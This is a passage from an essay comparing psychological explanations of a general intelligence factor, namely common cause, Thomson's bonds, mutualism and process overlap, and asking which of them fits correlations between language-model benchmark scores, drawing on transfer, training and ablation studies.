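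The tests correlate even though no bond needs to take part in every test. If twenty tests each drew on a random 64% of 1,000 bonds, every pair of tests would be expected to correlate at 0.64. The chance that a given bond belongs to all twenty tests would be 0.64²⁰, or about 1 in 7,500, so most likely none of the 1,000 bonds would be common to them all.

The model fell out of favour in the mid-twentieth century, until Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn revived it in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (2009). Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary later showed how to fit the model to real scores, in *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), and concluded that it and Spearman's are "statistically indistinguishable", although they describe the brain very differently. Shalizi has wondered whether some feature of the data other than correlations might distinguish them. In a notebook entry,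 *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), he points out that a single factor confines people's expected scores to a line, however many tests they take, while a large number of bonds imposes no such limit. This test would be useful only if everything besides the factor were noise, and Spearman also gave each test its own specific ability, which would persist if people retook the tests and would move their expected scores off the line.

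Two psychologists who favoured *g*, Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, raised three objections to the bonds model. First, a test with a high loading should draw on much of the mind, yet some very narrow tests have high loadings. Second, similar tests should share many bonds and correlate strongly. But repeating a list of digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating it backwards, a very similar task, while searching a display correlates highly with searching one's memory, though the two seem unrelated. Third, an injury that destroys some bonds should slightly harm every ability, but brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest.

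In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (2017), van der Maas, Kan and colleagues doubt that the facts behind these objections are robust. They also argue that some overlap is inevitable, because it is probably impossible to design a test that uses only one mental process. Another possible answer to the objection from brain damage is that the bonds for language lie close together in the brain, so a local injury could destroy language alone. Tests of language would then share more bonds than expected by chance, which would produce a group factor for verbal ability like the one psychologists find. However, the samples would no longer be random, so the simple formula would hold only approximately.

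Tredoux has a more basic complaint, that the bonds are Spearman's general ability cut into small pieces. Any bond can contribute to any test, and Thomson assigned each test a "richness", the fraction *p*, which serves the same purpose as a loading. A short calculation supports Tredoux. The total strength of all 100 bonds has a variance of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Its covariance with test A is 64, so their correlation is 64 / (8 × 10), or 0.8. This is exactly A's loading on the general factor, so the total is equivalent to *f*.

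But a total need not behave like a single property. Two people can have the same total from quite different bonds, for example one through a large vocabulary and the other through quick perception. No single gene, injury or lesson has to change all the bonds together. Thomson's total does not vary as a unit, so it is not a common cause in the sense of the second premise.

Tredoux also doubts that bonds could describe how a mind works. Complex problems have steps that depend on one another, so something has to divide the work and combine the results. Adding more independent elements doesn't do this. This is a fair criticism of the bonds as a theory of thinking, since Thomson never said what they were or how they work together. Jensen considered the theory too vague to refute directly.

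### Mutualism

The psychologist Han van der Maas took a third explanation from ecology. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), he, Dolan and colleagues imagine measuring the water quality, plants and animals of many lakes. Lakes that did well on one measure would tend to do well on the others, and a factor analysis might find a general factor of lake quality. Ecologists would explain this factor by interactions within each lake, rather than by a lake's equivalent of mental energy. They would expect clear water to help plants and plants to help fish, so that the whole lake improved or declined together.

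Children's abilities also help each other. A better short-term memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, and good strategies make more efficient use of memory. Knowing more words helps a child to work out grammar, and grammar gives clues to the meaning of new words. Van der Maas and colleagues describe the growth of each process *i* by

d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *aᵢxᵢ*(1 − *xᵢ*/*Kᵢ*) + *aᵢ* Σ *Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ*/*Kᵢ*,

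where the sum covers all the other processes *j*. The current level of the process is *xᵢ*, and *aᵢ* sets how fast it grows. The first term describes growth in isolation, which is rapid at first and stops when *xᵢ* reaches a limit *Kᵢ*, set by biology and environment. The second term adds the help that the process receives from the others, with *Mᵢⱼ* as the strength of the help from *j* to *i*. People differ in their limits, growth rates and starting levels, but the basic model has the same *M* for everyone.

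When growth stops, the right-hand side is zero, and the equation simplifies to *xᵢ* = *Kᵢ* + Σ*Mᵢⱼxⱼ*. With only two processes and mutual help of strength *c*, the final levels satisfy

*x*₁ = *K*₁ + *cx*₂ and *x*₂ = *K*₂ + *cx*₁,

and solving these two equations gives

*x*₁ = (*K*₁ + *cK*₂)/(1 − *c*²) and *x*₂ = (*K*₂ + *cK*₁)/(1 − *c*²).

If *c* = 0.5 and a person's limits are both 10, each process ends at 15/0.75 = 20. A second person has a limit of 13 for the first process and 10 for the second. That person's first process ends at 24 and the second at 22, so a higher limit for one process has raised both abilities.

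Now suppose that the two limits are independent across people and have equal variances. Leaving out the shared divisor, each final level has a variance of 1 + *c*² times the variance of a limit, and their covariance is 2*c* times that variance. The correlation is therefore

*r* = 2*c*/(1 + *c*²),

which for *c* = 0.5 is 1/1.25, or 0.8. The two abilities correlate strongly although nothing caused both limits to be high or low together.

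The same calculation weakens the genetic evidence for a common cause. If one set of genes affects the first limit and an independent set affects the second, both sets affect both abilities. When the two sets have equally large effects, the genetic correlation between the final levels is also 2*c*/(1 + *c*²). So if vocabulary and spatial skill had helped each other to grow, we would expect a genetic correlation of 0.5 or more between them.

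With more processes, much weaker help is enough. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 processes, independent limits and mutual help of 0.05 between every pair. The final levels correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well. They got almost the same pattern when they removed the mutual help and correlated the limits instead, as a common cause would. When they made help stronger within groups of four processes than between groups, a factor appeared for each group, with a general factor above them. The correlations could stay positive even if some interactions were harmful.

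If all the interactions are equal, mutualism implies exactly the same correlations as a one-factor model. Some other arrangements can be distinguished from a factor model. For example, if processes form a ring and help only their neighbours, no factor model matches the resulting correlations. A high loading is also ambiguous under mutualism, because a process may correlate strongly with the rest by helping many others or by receiving their help.

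The best evidence for mutualism comes from child development. In a 1949 study, Nancy Bayley found essentially no correlation between children's test scores in their first three years and their scores at 18, while scores from age 11 onwards predicted their scores at 18 well. The growth equation may explain this, because early scores depend on starting levels and growth rates, which do not appear in the formula for the final levels. The limits and the mutual help become important only as development proceeds.

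Gilles Gignac, a co-author of the later analysis of language models, has objected that *g* is already stable from about age three, when mutual help should have had little time to work. Van der Maas and Kan have published a rebuttal, and in one of the 2006 simulations the general factor formed very early and stayed stable. But that simulation used mutual help of 0.065 between 16 processes, and when 16 processes are equally connected, growth never stops if the help reaches 1/15, or about 0.067. Just below that threshold, at 0.065, the steady-state formula gives correlations of about 0.99 between the processes, far above the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of human tests. Mutualism might explain an early and stable *g* in some other way, such as through a home environment that raises all of a child's growth rates, but that reintroduces something like a common cause.

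In 2006, van der Maas and colleagues thought the best way to refute mutualism would be to find a variable that correlated perfectly with *g*. Their 2017 paper combines mutualism with overlapping processes and allows some processes to be more central than others. They note that in this broader model, a very central process such as working memory could correlate with *g* at close to 1. The change makes the theory more realistic, since it would be odd if every ability mattered equally to all the others, but it also removes the clearest way to test it.

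### Process overlap

Kovacs and Conway published process overlap theory in 2016. Like Thomson, they explain the correlations by processes that several tests share, but they also identify these as executive processes, which keep attention on the goal, shut out distractions and switch between parts of a task. Tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and spatial rotation all require some of these processes, while most other processes serve only one kind of content.

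The second difference from Thomson is that strengths and weaknesses no longer simply add up. To answer a question correctly, a person has to meet its executive demands and its specific demands separately. In the version that Conway and colleagues simulated, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−*G*)) × 1/(1 + e^(−*S*)).

Here *G* is the person's ability on the executive processes that the question needs, minus the question's executive difficulty, and *S* is the same for the specific processes. Each fraction is a probability between 0 and 1. With a value of −1 for a weak process and 3 for a strong one, the fractions are 0.27 and 0.95, and a verbal question gives these results:

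| | Weak verbal skill | Strong verbal skill |
|---|---|---|
| Weak executive processes | 7% | 26% |
| Strong executive processes | 26% | 91% |

A person with strong verbal skill and weak executive processes succeeds 26% of the time. Perfect verbal skill would raise this only to 27%, because the success rate can't exceed the executive fraction. If the two values were added, as in Thomson's model, they would total 2, and the person would succeed 88% of the time.

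In the table, weak verbal skill limits a score as much as weak executive processes do. But verbal skill matters for verbal tests, while executive processes are needed for verbal, spatial and numerical tests alike. Weak executive processes therefore lower scores on all three, which makes these scores correlate.

Kovacs and Conway also cite research in which different abilities correlate more strongly among people with low overall scores than among people with high scores. Their theory explains this pattern, while simple versions of the other models don't. Weak executive processes limit performance on everything, but strong ones rarely cause failure, so a person's results then depend mostly on specific skills, which vary independently. In 2006 van der Maas and colleagues found that researchers had not replicated the pattern consistently, but Kovacs and Conway rely on newer work, including a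 2017 meta-analysis. They also predicted that the pattern would be stronger in working memory tasks, which draw on executive processes, than in simple memory tasks, and later confirmed this.

Experimental evidence also supports a role for executive processes. In *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, people did worse on difficult pattern puzzles when experimenters placed an extra load on the executive part of working memory. Loading the parts that store words or images had no such effect.

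Kovacs and Conway therefore see *g* as a result of these abilities, not their cause, much as socioeconomic status results from a person's income, education and social standing. In their theory, the executive processes are largely separate, and none has to be involved in every test.

Conway and colleagues showed by simulation that scores produced in this way can look as if a single general ability produced them. They gave each of 1,000 simulated people 200 independent processes, with 50 executive processes and 50 each for verbal, spatial and fluid reasoning. On average, a verbal or spatial question drew on six executive processes and 14 specific ones, while a fluid reasoning question drew on 14 executive processes and six specific ones. A standard statistical model with *g* at the top fitted the scores very well, although the simulation included no general ability.

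Whether the simulation lacked a general ability depends on how the term is defined. Each question used only a few of the 50 executive processes, but each test had 100 questions, so each process contributed to about a dozen questions on every verbal and spatial test and to more on the reasoning tests. Averaged over its questions, every test used nearly the same mixture of executive processes. A supporter of *g* could call that mixture general ability, as Tredoux does with the total of Thomson's bonds. Kovacs and Conway would answer that a mixture of 50 independent processes is an average and can't act as one cause.

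A harder problem for the theory is that measured executive processes correlate only weakly with reasoning. In *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* (2021), Frischkorn and von Bastian reanalysed the scores of 237 young adults on four reasoning tests and 12 executive tasks. The executive tasks required people to ignore misleading information, switch between rules, or clear old information from memory. To isolate an executive process, they compared conditions that needed it with otherwise similar conditions that needed it less. The slowing specific to executive demands correlated with reasoning at between 0.02 and −0.22. General response time correlated more strongly, at −0.17 to −0.36, with faster people reasoning better. Mental speed, one of the old candidates for a common cause, therefore predicted reasoning better than the processes that Kovacs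 and Conway emphasise, though still only modestly.

Conway and colleagues found a similar result when they reanalysed three earlier datasets, where only one of three executive functions accounted for a unique part of *g*. They attribute this to the tasks, which are often unreliable and involve other processes besides the intended one. This is plausible, but Frischkorn and von Bastian used statistical methods that remove much of the unreliability. However, nearly all of their participants had at least finished secondary school, and process overlap theory predicts that executive limits matter least among able people, so a broader sample might show stronger correlations. Until someone finds executive measures that predict *g* well, the central part of the theory remains plausible but unconfirmed. Kovacs and Conway acknowledge that they have so far defined the executive processes only in general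 terms.

### Evidence from development, training and brain damage

All four theories can account for positive correlations and a strong first factor, so choosing between them requires other evidence. They are also compatible with one another, so the realistic question is how much each mechanism contributes. Van der Maas and colleagues argued in 2017 that tests surely overlap to some extent, that abilities surely help each other somewhat, and that some processes are probably more important than others.

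If a common cause is present from birth, abilities should be correlated early and infant scores should predict adult ones. In the simplest form of mutualism, infant scores should not predict adult ability, and van der Maas and colleagues said in advance that a correlation between the two would be a problem for their theory. Gustavson, Borriello and colleagues have since found such a correlation in *Stability of general cognitive ability from infancy to adulthood* (2025), a study of more than 1,000 twins. Tests at seven months helped to predict cognitive ability at age 30, according to the University of Colorado Boulder, where the lead author works. However, the link was weak, and ability became highly stable only after about age three, according to Hedrih's (2025) summary of the study.

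A weak correlation between infant and later test scores is little evidence against mutualism or for a common cause. Mutualism would produce one if children who start ahead also have slightly higher limits, and van der Maas and colleagues had already accepted that a low correlation might exist. A common cause would predict a strong correlation unless infant tests measure that cause badly, which they may well do, since babies can't do arithmetic or define words.

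The correlations among infants' own abilities are more informative, but the results conflict. Van der Maas and colleagues cite a study of infants aged seven and twelve months in which different tests correlated much less than they usually do in older children, as mutualism predicts. *The latent structure of emerging cognitive abilities*, a study of 567 twins aged five months, found a general factor across five scales of development, with signs of shared genetic influences. The important question is how strong this factor is at five months and whether it then grows. Researchers could test mutualism more directly by following the same children for years and checking whether unusual progress in one ability leads to later progress in another.

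Training experiments can distinguish the theories because each implies a different amount of transfer, meaning improvement in abilities that a person did not practise. In Spearman's model, practice that improves only the specific part of one test does not improve the others, while a treatment that raised the common cause would improve them all. In Thomson's model, if training on test A strengthens each of its 64 bonds by the same small amount, test B improves by 0.56 times as much as A in standard deviations, which equals the correlation between them. Mutualism implies less transfer than this. With 16 processes and mutual help of 0.05, raising one process's limit improves each of the others by only a sixth as much as the process itself, although the correlation between any two processes is about 0.5 because many small indirect influences add up.

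Actual transfer is often weak and limited to related abilities, as van der Maas and colleagues noted in 2017. This fits mutualism better than it fits a version of the bonds model in which practice strengthens bonds evenly. It does not rule out a common cause, since most training may not affect that cause. It is also possible that training raises a person's current level without raising the limit. The growth equation then implies that the gain will fade, because a process's final level doesn't depend on its starting level.

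Process overlap theory predicts more specifically that if training ever did strengthen an executive process, scores should rise on many kinds of tests, and most among people whose executive processes had been weak. In the numerical example, raising a weak executive value from −1 to 0 lifts the success rate of a person with strong verbal skill from 26% to 48%, while raising a strong value from 3 to 4 lifts it only from 91% to 94%.

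Brain damage shows which abilities still depend on one another in adults. Van der Maas and colleagues argue that mutualism is compatible with selective damage, because abilities may depend on each other while they develop and become independent later. For instance, a learner relies on short-term memory to acquire a skill but may not need it once the skill is automatic. Their equation does not include this change. In the example with two processes that both end at 20, destroying the first would make the second fall back to 10, its limit without help. Explaining selective damage therefore requires the additional, reasonable assumption that the mutual help fades once an ability has matured.

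The effects of damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, are closer to what process overlap theory would predict. Patients with this damage lose track of what they are supposed to be doing, and Kovacs and Conway cite research in which healthy people with low fluid reasoning had the same difficulty. But damage to a common cause located in the same region would have the same effect. The two theories differ over whether an injury can take away one executive process and leave the others intact. If different injuries in this region lowered different sets of test scores, that would be evidence for several general processes, while the same pattern of decline across all the tests would favour a common cause.

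## Which explanation fits language models

AI researchers can copy a language model, train the copies on different material and compare their scores, whereas psychologists can't raise the same child twice, with and without extra arithmetic lessons. Researchers can also remove part of the network and see which skills get worse. These experiments test the second premise, that the general factor comes from a single faculty, more directly than correlations between benchmarks can.

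### What would play each part

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. In post-training, developers adjust it further, for instance to follow instructions or solve mathematics problems.

The leading candidate for a common cause is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More compute allows a larger network and more text, which usually improve a model's predictions on every subject. Better data could have the same broad effect. If compute and data quality caused all the correlations, a sample of models that matched on both would show no general factor. In the construct validity study described earlier, removing the effect of model size, a rough stand-in for compute, weakened the correlations between reasoning tasks but left most of their strength.

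In a language model, Thomson's bonds would be pieces of knowledge and circuits, which are small parts of the network that perform particular operations. A physics problem and a programming exercise might share circuits for algebra but also use many that they don't share. Training on one skill should then improve other skills according to how many bonds they share with it. If training strengthens bonds evenly, transfer between two tests matches their correlation, as it would in people, so it should be equally strong in both directions.

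Mutualism would occur through transfer during training, where learning one skill makes another easier to learn. A model that can program might need fewer examples to learn logic. The effect could be stronger in one direction than the other.

If process overlap is the explanation, the most likely bottlenecks are instruction following and memory for long texts. A model that works out the right answer but presents it in the wrong form may get no credit in any subject. A model that loses track of the beginning of a long document will fail questions about both law and software. Improving either ability should raise a model's scores on many tests, but only if that ability was limiting them.

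A fifth explanation, which has no close human counterpart, is that developers may pay to improve every skill at once, buying mathematics problems, programming exercises and simulated office work, with richer companies buying more of everything. Krakauer notes that companies optimise their models for benchmarks they already know, a feedback loop that intelligence testing lacks. *Leaderboard Incentives* analyses this competition as a game and proves that it has no Nash equilibrium under current benchmarks, meaning that whatever the developers choose, at least one could gain by changing only its own choice. The paper offers this as one reason developers strategise in opaque ways.

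The five explanations differ in what they predict for experiments:

| Explanation | Training on one skill | Disabling part of the network |
|---|---|---|
| One faculty | Improves every skill if it strengthens the faculty, and otherwise only the trained one | Lowers all scores if the part belongs to the faculty |
| Bonds | Improves other skills in proportion to overlap, equally in both directions | Usually lowers many scores slightly |
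| Mutualism | Makes other skills somewhat easier to learn | May affect one skill only, if skills no longer depend on each other |
| Process overlap | Improves many skills if it relieves a bottleneck | Lowers many scores if the part serves a shared process |
| Separate investment | Leaves other skills unchanged | Lowers only the scores that depend on that part |

### A common cause outside the model

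Compute and money are causes outside the model, and either could produce a general factor without any general faculty inside. Imagine that many companies each sell a bundle of five programs, which play chess, translate, identify photographs, forecast the weather and transcribe speech. The programs share no code and no data. Suppose that the score of each program is

score = budget + luck.

All five programs in a bundle have the same budget, which has a variance of 3 across companies. Luck is independent for each program and has a variance of 1. Each score therefore has a variance of 4, and any two programs in a bundle share 3 of that, so their scores correlate at 3/4 = 0.75. The first eigenvalue is 1 + 4 × 0.75 = 4, so the first component accounts for 80% of the variance. A model with one common factor fits perfectly. But deleting a company's chess program would not affect its translation,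 and hiring a chess champion would improve only its chess.

A language model is more integrated than this, since one network does all the tasks. But the correlations would look the same either way, so they can't show how integrated it is.

Krakauer suggests that the factor is closer to a real mechanism if it reflects the models' shared design, such as the standard transformer architecture, and closer to a statistical summary if it reflects shared training text. Neither can be the whole cause, because what all the models share can't explain why some score higher than others. At most, the shared architecture explains why extra compute raises many scores together.

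### "Deep" and "contingent" readings

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could explain its benchmark data. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities, and each takes completely separate work to improve. Developers do all of this work because customers want models that can do everything.

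AI history has examples that resemble each world. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict fairly unselected web text and then outdid specialised programs at many language tasks.

Benchmark correlations barely distinguish the two worlds. The bundles of programs are an extreme contingent world, but replacing "budget" with "ability" in the equation gives a deep world with the same correlations. Evidence therefore has to come from departures from the pattern. Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in the "Claudiness" component, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers the heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, but admits that developers might spend this money even if skills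 transferred well.

Epoch AI also proposes testing models on something unusual and checking whether the scores follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it. Tests on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which would make the known examples unrepresentative.

There is a third possibility besides the two worlds. A developer might have one method, such as more pretraining, that improves thousands of separate abilities without separate work on each. This would look deep to the developer because all the abilities improve together, but the model would contain no single ability behind them. The second premise requires the stronger claim that the model does contain one.

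### Giving every model the same preparation

If developers create the general factor by preparing their models for many kinds of test, it should shrink when all models receive the same preparation. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) reports a relevant experiment. Its method comes from Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), who argued that one family of models can seem better than another only because it has had more practice at the test task.

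Zhang and colleagues used 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and 24 benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. For each benchmark, they trained a fresh copy of every model on that benchmark's practice questions, then tested it on separate questions. They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

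| | Without extra training | With equal training |
|---|---|---|
| Average Kendall's tau between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| First component, all 61 models | 70% | 86% |
| First component, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

Excluding ties, two benchmarks put about 88% of model pairs in the same order after the training, up from 76%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Uneven preparation had therefore been obscuring the general factor, which is the opposite of what the pure investment explanation predicts.

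The result is less decisive for today's leading models. Models in the sample ranged from 70 million parameters to 200 times as many, which guarantees large differences in overall ability. A light round of training also can't even out the differences created by years of spending on programming or office work. Some of the increase may also come from lower noise, if weak models had been answering at random on tests whose format they couldn't handle.

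A model's position on the strengthened factor rose with its pretraining compute. General ability also rose with pretraining compute in a separate analysis of models on a public leaderboard, described below. Zhang and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted text published in 2025, after the model's release. Among models that had only been pretrained, this measure was taken before the extra training and agreed well with their later benchmark ranks, with an average tau of 0.78.

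Skill at predicting text may combine many separate abilities rather than being a single faculty, just as a car's horsepower depends on many separate parts. A prediction score is an average over text on every subject. Knowing more chemistry improves the score on chemistry articles, and knowing more grammar improves it on nearly all text.

Preparation also explains some differences that look like differences in reasoning. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) studied small mathematics models before and after other researchers had trained them to reason. In published scores, the trained versions of one model beat the original by about 27 percentage points on average. Wang and Heckel then gave all versions the same practice. First they rewarded each model for solving one question with a known answer. Then they let it attempt the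 benchmark's questions many times and rewarded answers that matched its own most common answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

The gap almost disappeared. In a check on the method, models did about equally well on the half of the questions they had not practised on. The main exception was a group of models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. These models kept a consistent lead. Some training evidently adds ability that practice with the test can't, but much of what looks like added ability is familiarity with the task.

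### Instruction following as a bottleneck

Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, tried to work out which abilities affect which others. They used the scores of 4,576 models on six benchmarks. Many of these models are modified versions of the same few base models, which are the models that pretraining produces. Comparing versions of one base model holds pretraining constant, so the differences come from how people modified it afterwards.

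Their method first looks for independent sources of variation among the versions of each base model. It then searches for an ordering of abilities in which each source directly changes one ability and affects others only through it. The same ordering, and the same link between abilities and benchmarks, must work for every base model. For four base models from the Llama and Qwen families, they settled on a chain of three abilities. General problem solving affects instruction following, which affects advanced mathematics.

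The chain depends on the choice of models. In a 2025 blog post about the work, Jin and colleagues explain that when they added two more base models, the first ability became a contrast between general reasoning and instruction following. They consider the link from instruction following to mathematics more robust. General ability seems to come mostly from pretraining. A curve based on pretraining compute, with a small adjustment for post-training, accounted for 57% of the variance in scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

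Jin and colleagues also tested the link to mathematics directly by training four models on examples from IFEval, a benchmark of instruction following:

| | IFEval before | IFEval after | Hard mathematics before | Hard mathematics after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% | 50% | 23% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% | 55% | 29% | 32% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% | 63% | 13% | 12% |

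The two Qwen models improved at mathematics without practising it, as process overlap predicts if poor instruction following had been holding them back. Their mathematics scores rose by a relative 10% to 22%. The same relative gain would have raised Llama's score only from 5% to about 6%, so its result is weak evidence for or against this explanation. Gemma's score would have risen to at least 14%, but it fell slightly.

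A bottleneck that explained the general factor would have to affect many tests, but scores on the other four benchmarks changed by at most four percentage points, and some fell. Those benchmarks are multiple-choice, so following instructions about answer format probably matters little for them. Instruction following can therefore limit some scores, but it is unlikely to be the main source of the correlations. The experiment doesn't show how much long-text memory or other shared processes contribute.

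### Does training on one skill improve others?

Many researchers have tested transfer with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries to solve problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained copies of two Qwen models, each on 3,000 problems from one of six domains: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and reading tables. They then tested every copy in all six.

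Scores in mathematics, programming and science improved after training in other domains, while scores in the other three domains improved mainly after training on their own problems. Even in mathematics and programming, outside training raised scores much more on the easier tests than on the harder ones. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports a similar division in a smaller Qwen model, where training in any of four domains raised mathematics scores, but logic and puzzle scores rose mainly after training on their own data.

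This asymmetry is a problem for the simple bonds model, which predicts equal transfer in both directions. But the asymmetry might partly reflect the difficulty of the tests. The models scored close to zero on the hardest ones, where a small but real gain in ability might not produce a single extra correct answer. Unequal transfer fits mutualism better, but mutualism still requires most of the effects to be positive.

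Training in one domain sometimes lowers scores in another. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that mathematics training improved puzzle solving but often reduced programming scores. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a model trained only on the harder mathematics problems did better at mathematics than one trained on the full range of difficulty, but it scored 73% instead of 82% on a basic programming test. The harm in this experiment depended on which mathematics problems the model saw, so the result doesn't show that mathematics and programming compete in general.

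*Breaking Barriers* (2025) compared existing models before and after post-training. Models trained only on programming gained 9.5 percentage points in programming and 15.4 in mathematics. Those trained only on mathematics gained 2.2 points in mathematics and 4.8 in programming. But training on mathematics, programming or both lowered scores on knowledge-heavy tasks by an average of 0.3 points. Training on knowledge-heavy tasks did improve scores in mathematics and programming.

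Oddly, both groups gained more in the other subject than in the one they trained on. If programming practice improved mathematics by improving programming skill, we would expect the larger gain in programming. The tests or the choice of models might explain the difference, but the training may also have improved something both subjects need, such as finishing a long calculation or stating the answer clearly.

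*REASONING GYM* (2025) contains a similar case. Training a small Qwen model on algorithmic tasks improved algebra by 29% and geometry by 22%. Training on games improved algebra by 22%, even though the model remained poor at the games. The algebra gain from games therefore seems more likely to have come from a shared process or better familiarity with how to answer than from skill at the games.

Cheng and colleagues tried to guard against this problem by training each model until its scores stopped rising and by repeating the experiment with a larger model that already followed instructions better. The pattern stayed the same. They suggest that the models had already learned much mathematics, programming and science in pretraining, and that almost any later training could bring it out. They also cite experiments in which Qwen models improved at mathematics after receiving random or even incorrect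 rewards. The effect was much weaker in other model families. Since several of the transfer studies used Qwen models, easy transfer to mathematics may be partly specific to that family.

Bringing out an existing skill is different from skills helping each other grow, which is what mutualism describes. Such help could still be common during pretraining, when models acquire most of their skills, and experiments on later training would miss it. A fair test would pretrain models from scratch with some subjects left out and check whether scores on the remaining subjects fell.

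Tool use is a clearer example of a process that serves many tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) trained a model to run computer code while solving mathematics problems, and its skill with the tool carried over to other kinds of reasoning. The researchers encouraged this transfer by giving the tool the same interface for every task. As process overlap theory predicts, a developer could therefore raise scores in many fields by improving one process, without making the model better at everything.

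A specialised model can score well on one skill and very badly on another. Cheng and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained mainly on mathematics with their own model of the same size, trained on all six domains. The mathematics model scored 47.5% on a mathematics competition exam, and the broader model scored 34.9%. On a type of logic puzzle, the mathematics model scored 0.5% and the broader model 45.2%. The puzzle gives partial credit, so even guesses should earn more than 0.5%, and the mathematics model may have failed to answer in the required form. Even so, the training that made it much better at competition mathematics had not prepared it for the puzzle.

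These results don't fit a single faculty that later training strengthens, because strengthening it would have to improve mathematics while leaving knowledge-heavy tasks unchanged and sometimes making programming worse. A defender of the second premise could reply that pretraining builds the faculty and later training only changes how a model uses it. The link between compute and the general factor is consistent with this reply, but also with a network that acquires many separate skills as it grows. The transfer experiments favour separate skills, with some shared processes and some help between related skills, though they don't show how much each contributes.

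Separate investment in each skill also remains important. When Cheng and colleagues trained one model on all six domains together, it did about as well in each domain as the specialised copies, and sometimes better. At least at this scale, developers can therefore train a model in many skills with little interference, and improve it broadly even where the skills don't help each other.

### Removing parts of a network

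Ablation, which means disabling part of a model, could distinguish the remaining possibilities. *H-Probes* (2026) looked for how models internally represent hierarchies, such as family trees or nested lists. It used probes, simple statistical tools that read a property from a network's internal activity, to find where a model represents depth in a tree and distance between two points on it. Removing that small part of the representation made the model worse at navigating trees.

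Information about hierarchical structure was also present when models solved school mathematics problems, and removing it had some effect there too. Hierarchical structure could therefore be one of the reusable pieces that a bonds or process overlap account requires. The evidence is limited because the trees were small and the removal may also have disturbed overlapping information.

All five explanations are compatible with damage that harms one kind of task, but they differ on what happens to the other kinds. An informative experiment would disable many parts of one model, one at a time, and retest it on a wide range of benchmarks after each. If the only damage that lowered all the scores also left the model unable to write a coherent sentence, that would be poor evidence for a faculty of intelligence, because losing basic language could lower every score, much as a failed power supply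 stops every program on a computer. Stronger evidence would be a part whose removal impaired reasoning in every subject but left fluent writing and simple recall intact.

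## What differences between models say about one model

Even if one faculty explained all the differences between models, the argument would still need its third premise, that the same faculty produces each individual model's performance.

### A hundred identical copies

If a hundred exact copies of a capable model took the same five benchmarks with the randomness in their answers turned off, they would all get the same score on each benchmark. Each set of scores would have zero variance, so the correlations between benchmarks would be undefined, because calculating them would mean dividing by zero. There would be no factor to extract, even though each copy could solve every problem that the original could.

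In ordinary use, copies do differ slightly, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. Suppose each benchmark has 400 questions and each copy has an 80% chance of answering each one correctly. The scores will then have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or two percentage points. But a copy that is lucky in mathematics is no more likely to be lucky in law, so the expected correlations between benchmarks are zero. The first component will therefore account for only somewhat more than 20% of the variance, the minimum possible with five tests.

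If we turn the randomness off again and replace one of the hundred copies with a weaker model that scores lower on all five benchmarks, ninety-nine models share the higher score on each benchmark and one has the lower score. Every correlation is therefore 1, and the first component accounts for all the variance. Replacing one model has created a perfect general factor where there was none, without changing anything inside the other ninety-nine copies.

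Conversely, a strong factor can appear among systems with no internal unity. In the earlier example of bundles of five unrelated programs, differences in company budgets made the programs' scores correlate at 0.75. Now suppose one company's total budget is fixed, but each year it moves money between programs, and their scores rise and fall accordingly. The five changes must add up to zero, so if the programs' scores vary equally, the average correlation between two programs' changes is −1/4, by the same arithmetic that made Krakauer's leftover correlations negative. Within this company, chess tends to improve when translation gets worse, even though companies with better chess programs tend to have better translation programs too.

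### Einstein's intelligence

Borsboom and colleagues argue that general intelligence, as psychologists use the concept, describes how people differ from one another rather than something at work inside each person. They imagine Einstein taking an intelligence test and meeting the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in working memory, recalls the idea of addition and tries a few rules until he notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. This account includes perception, memory and insight, but not general intelligence. People who say that Einstein could not have come up with *E* = *mc*² without his extraordinary intelligence treat it as a force within him. This is a fallacy of division, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a whole must be true of its parts.

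Borsboom and colleagues argue that saying Einstein would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent only compares him with somebody else. Height is different. If Einstein had been taller, he could have reached a higher shelf, and platform shoes would show this because they would make him taller in the same sense in which other people are taller than he is. Intelligence might work like height, but a factor found by comparing people doesn't show that it does.

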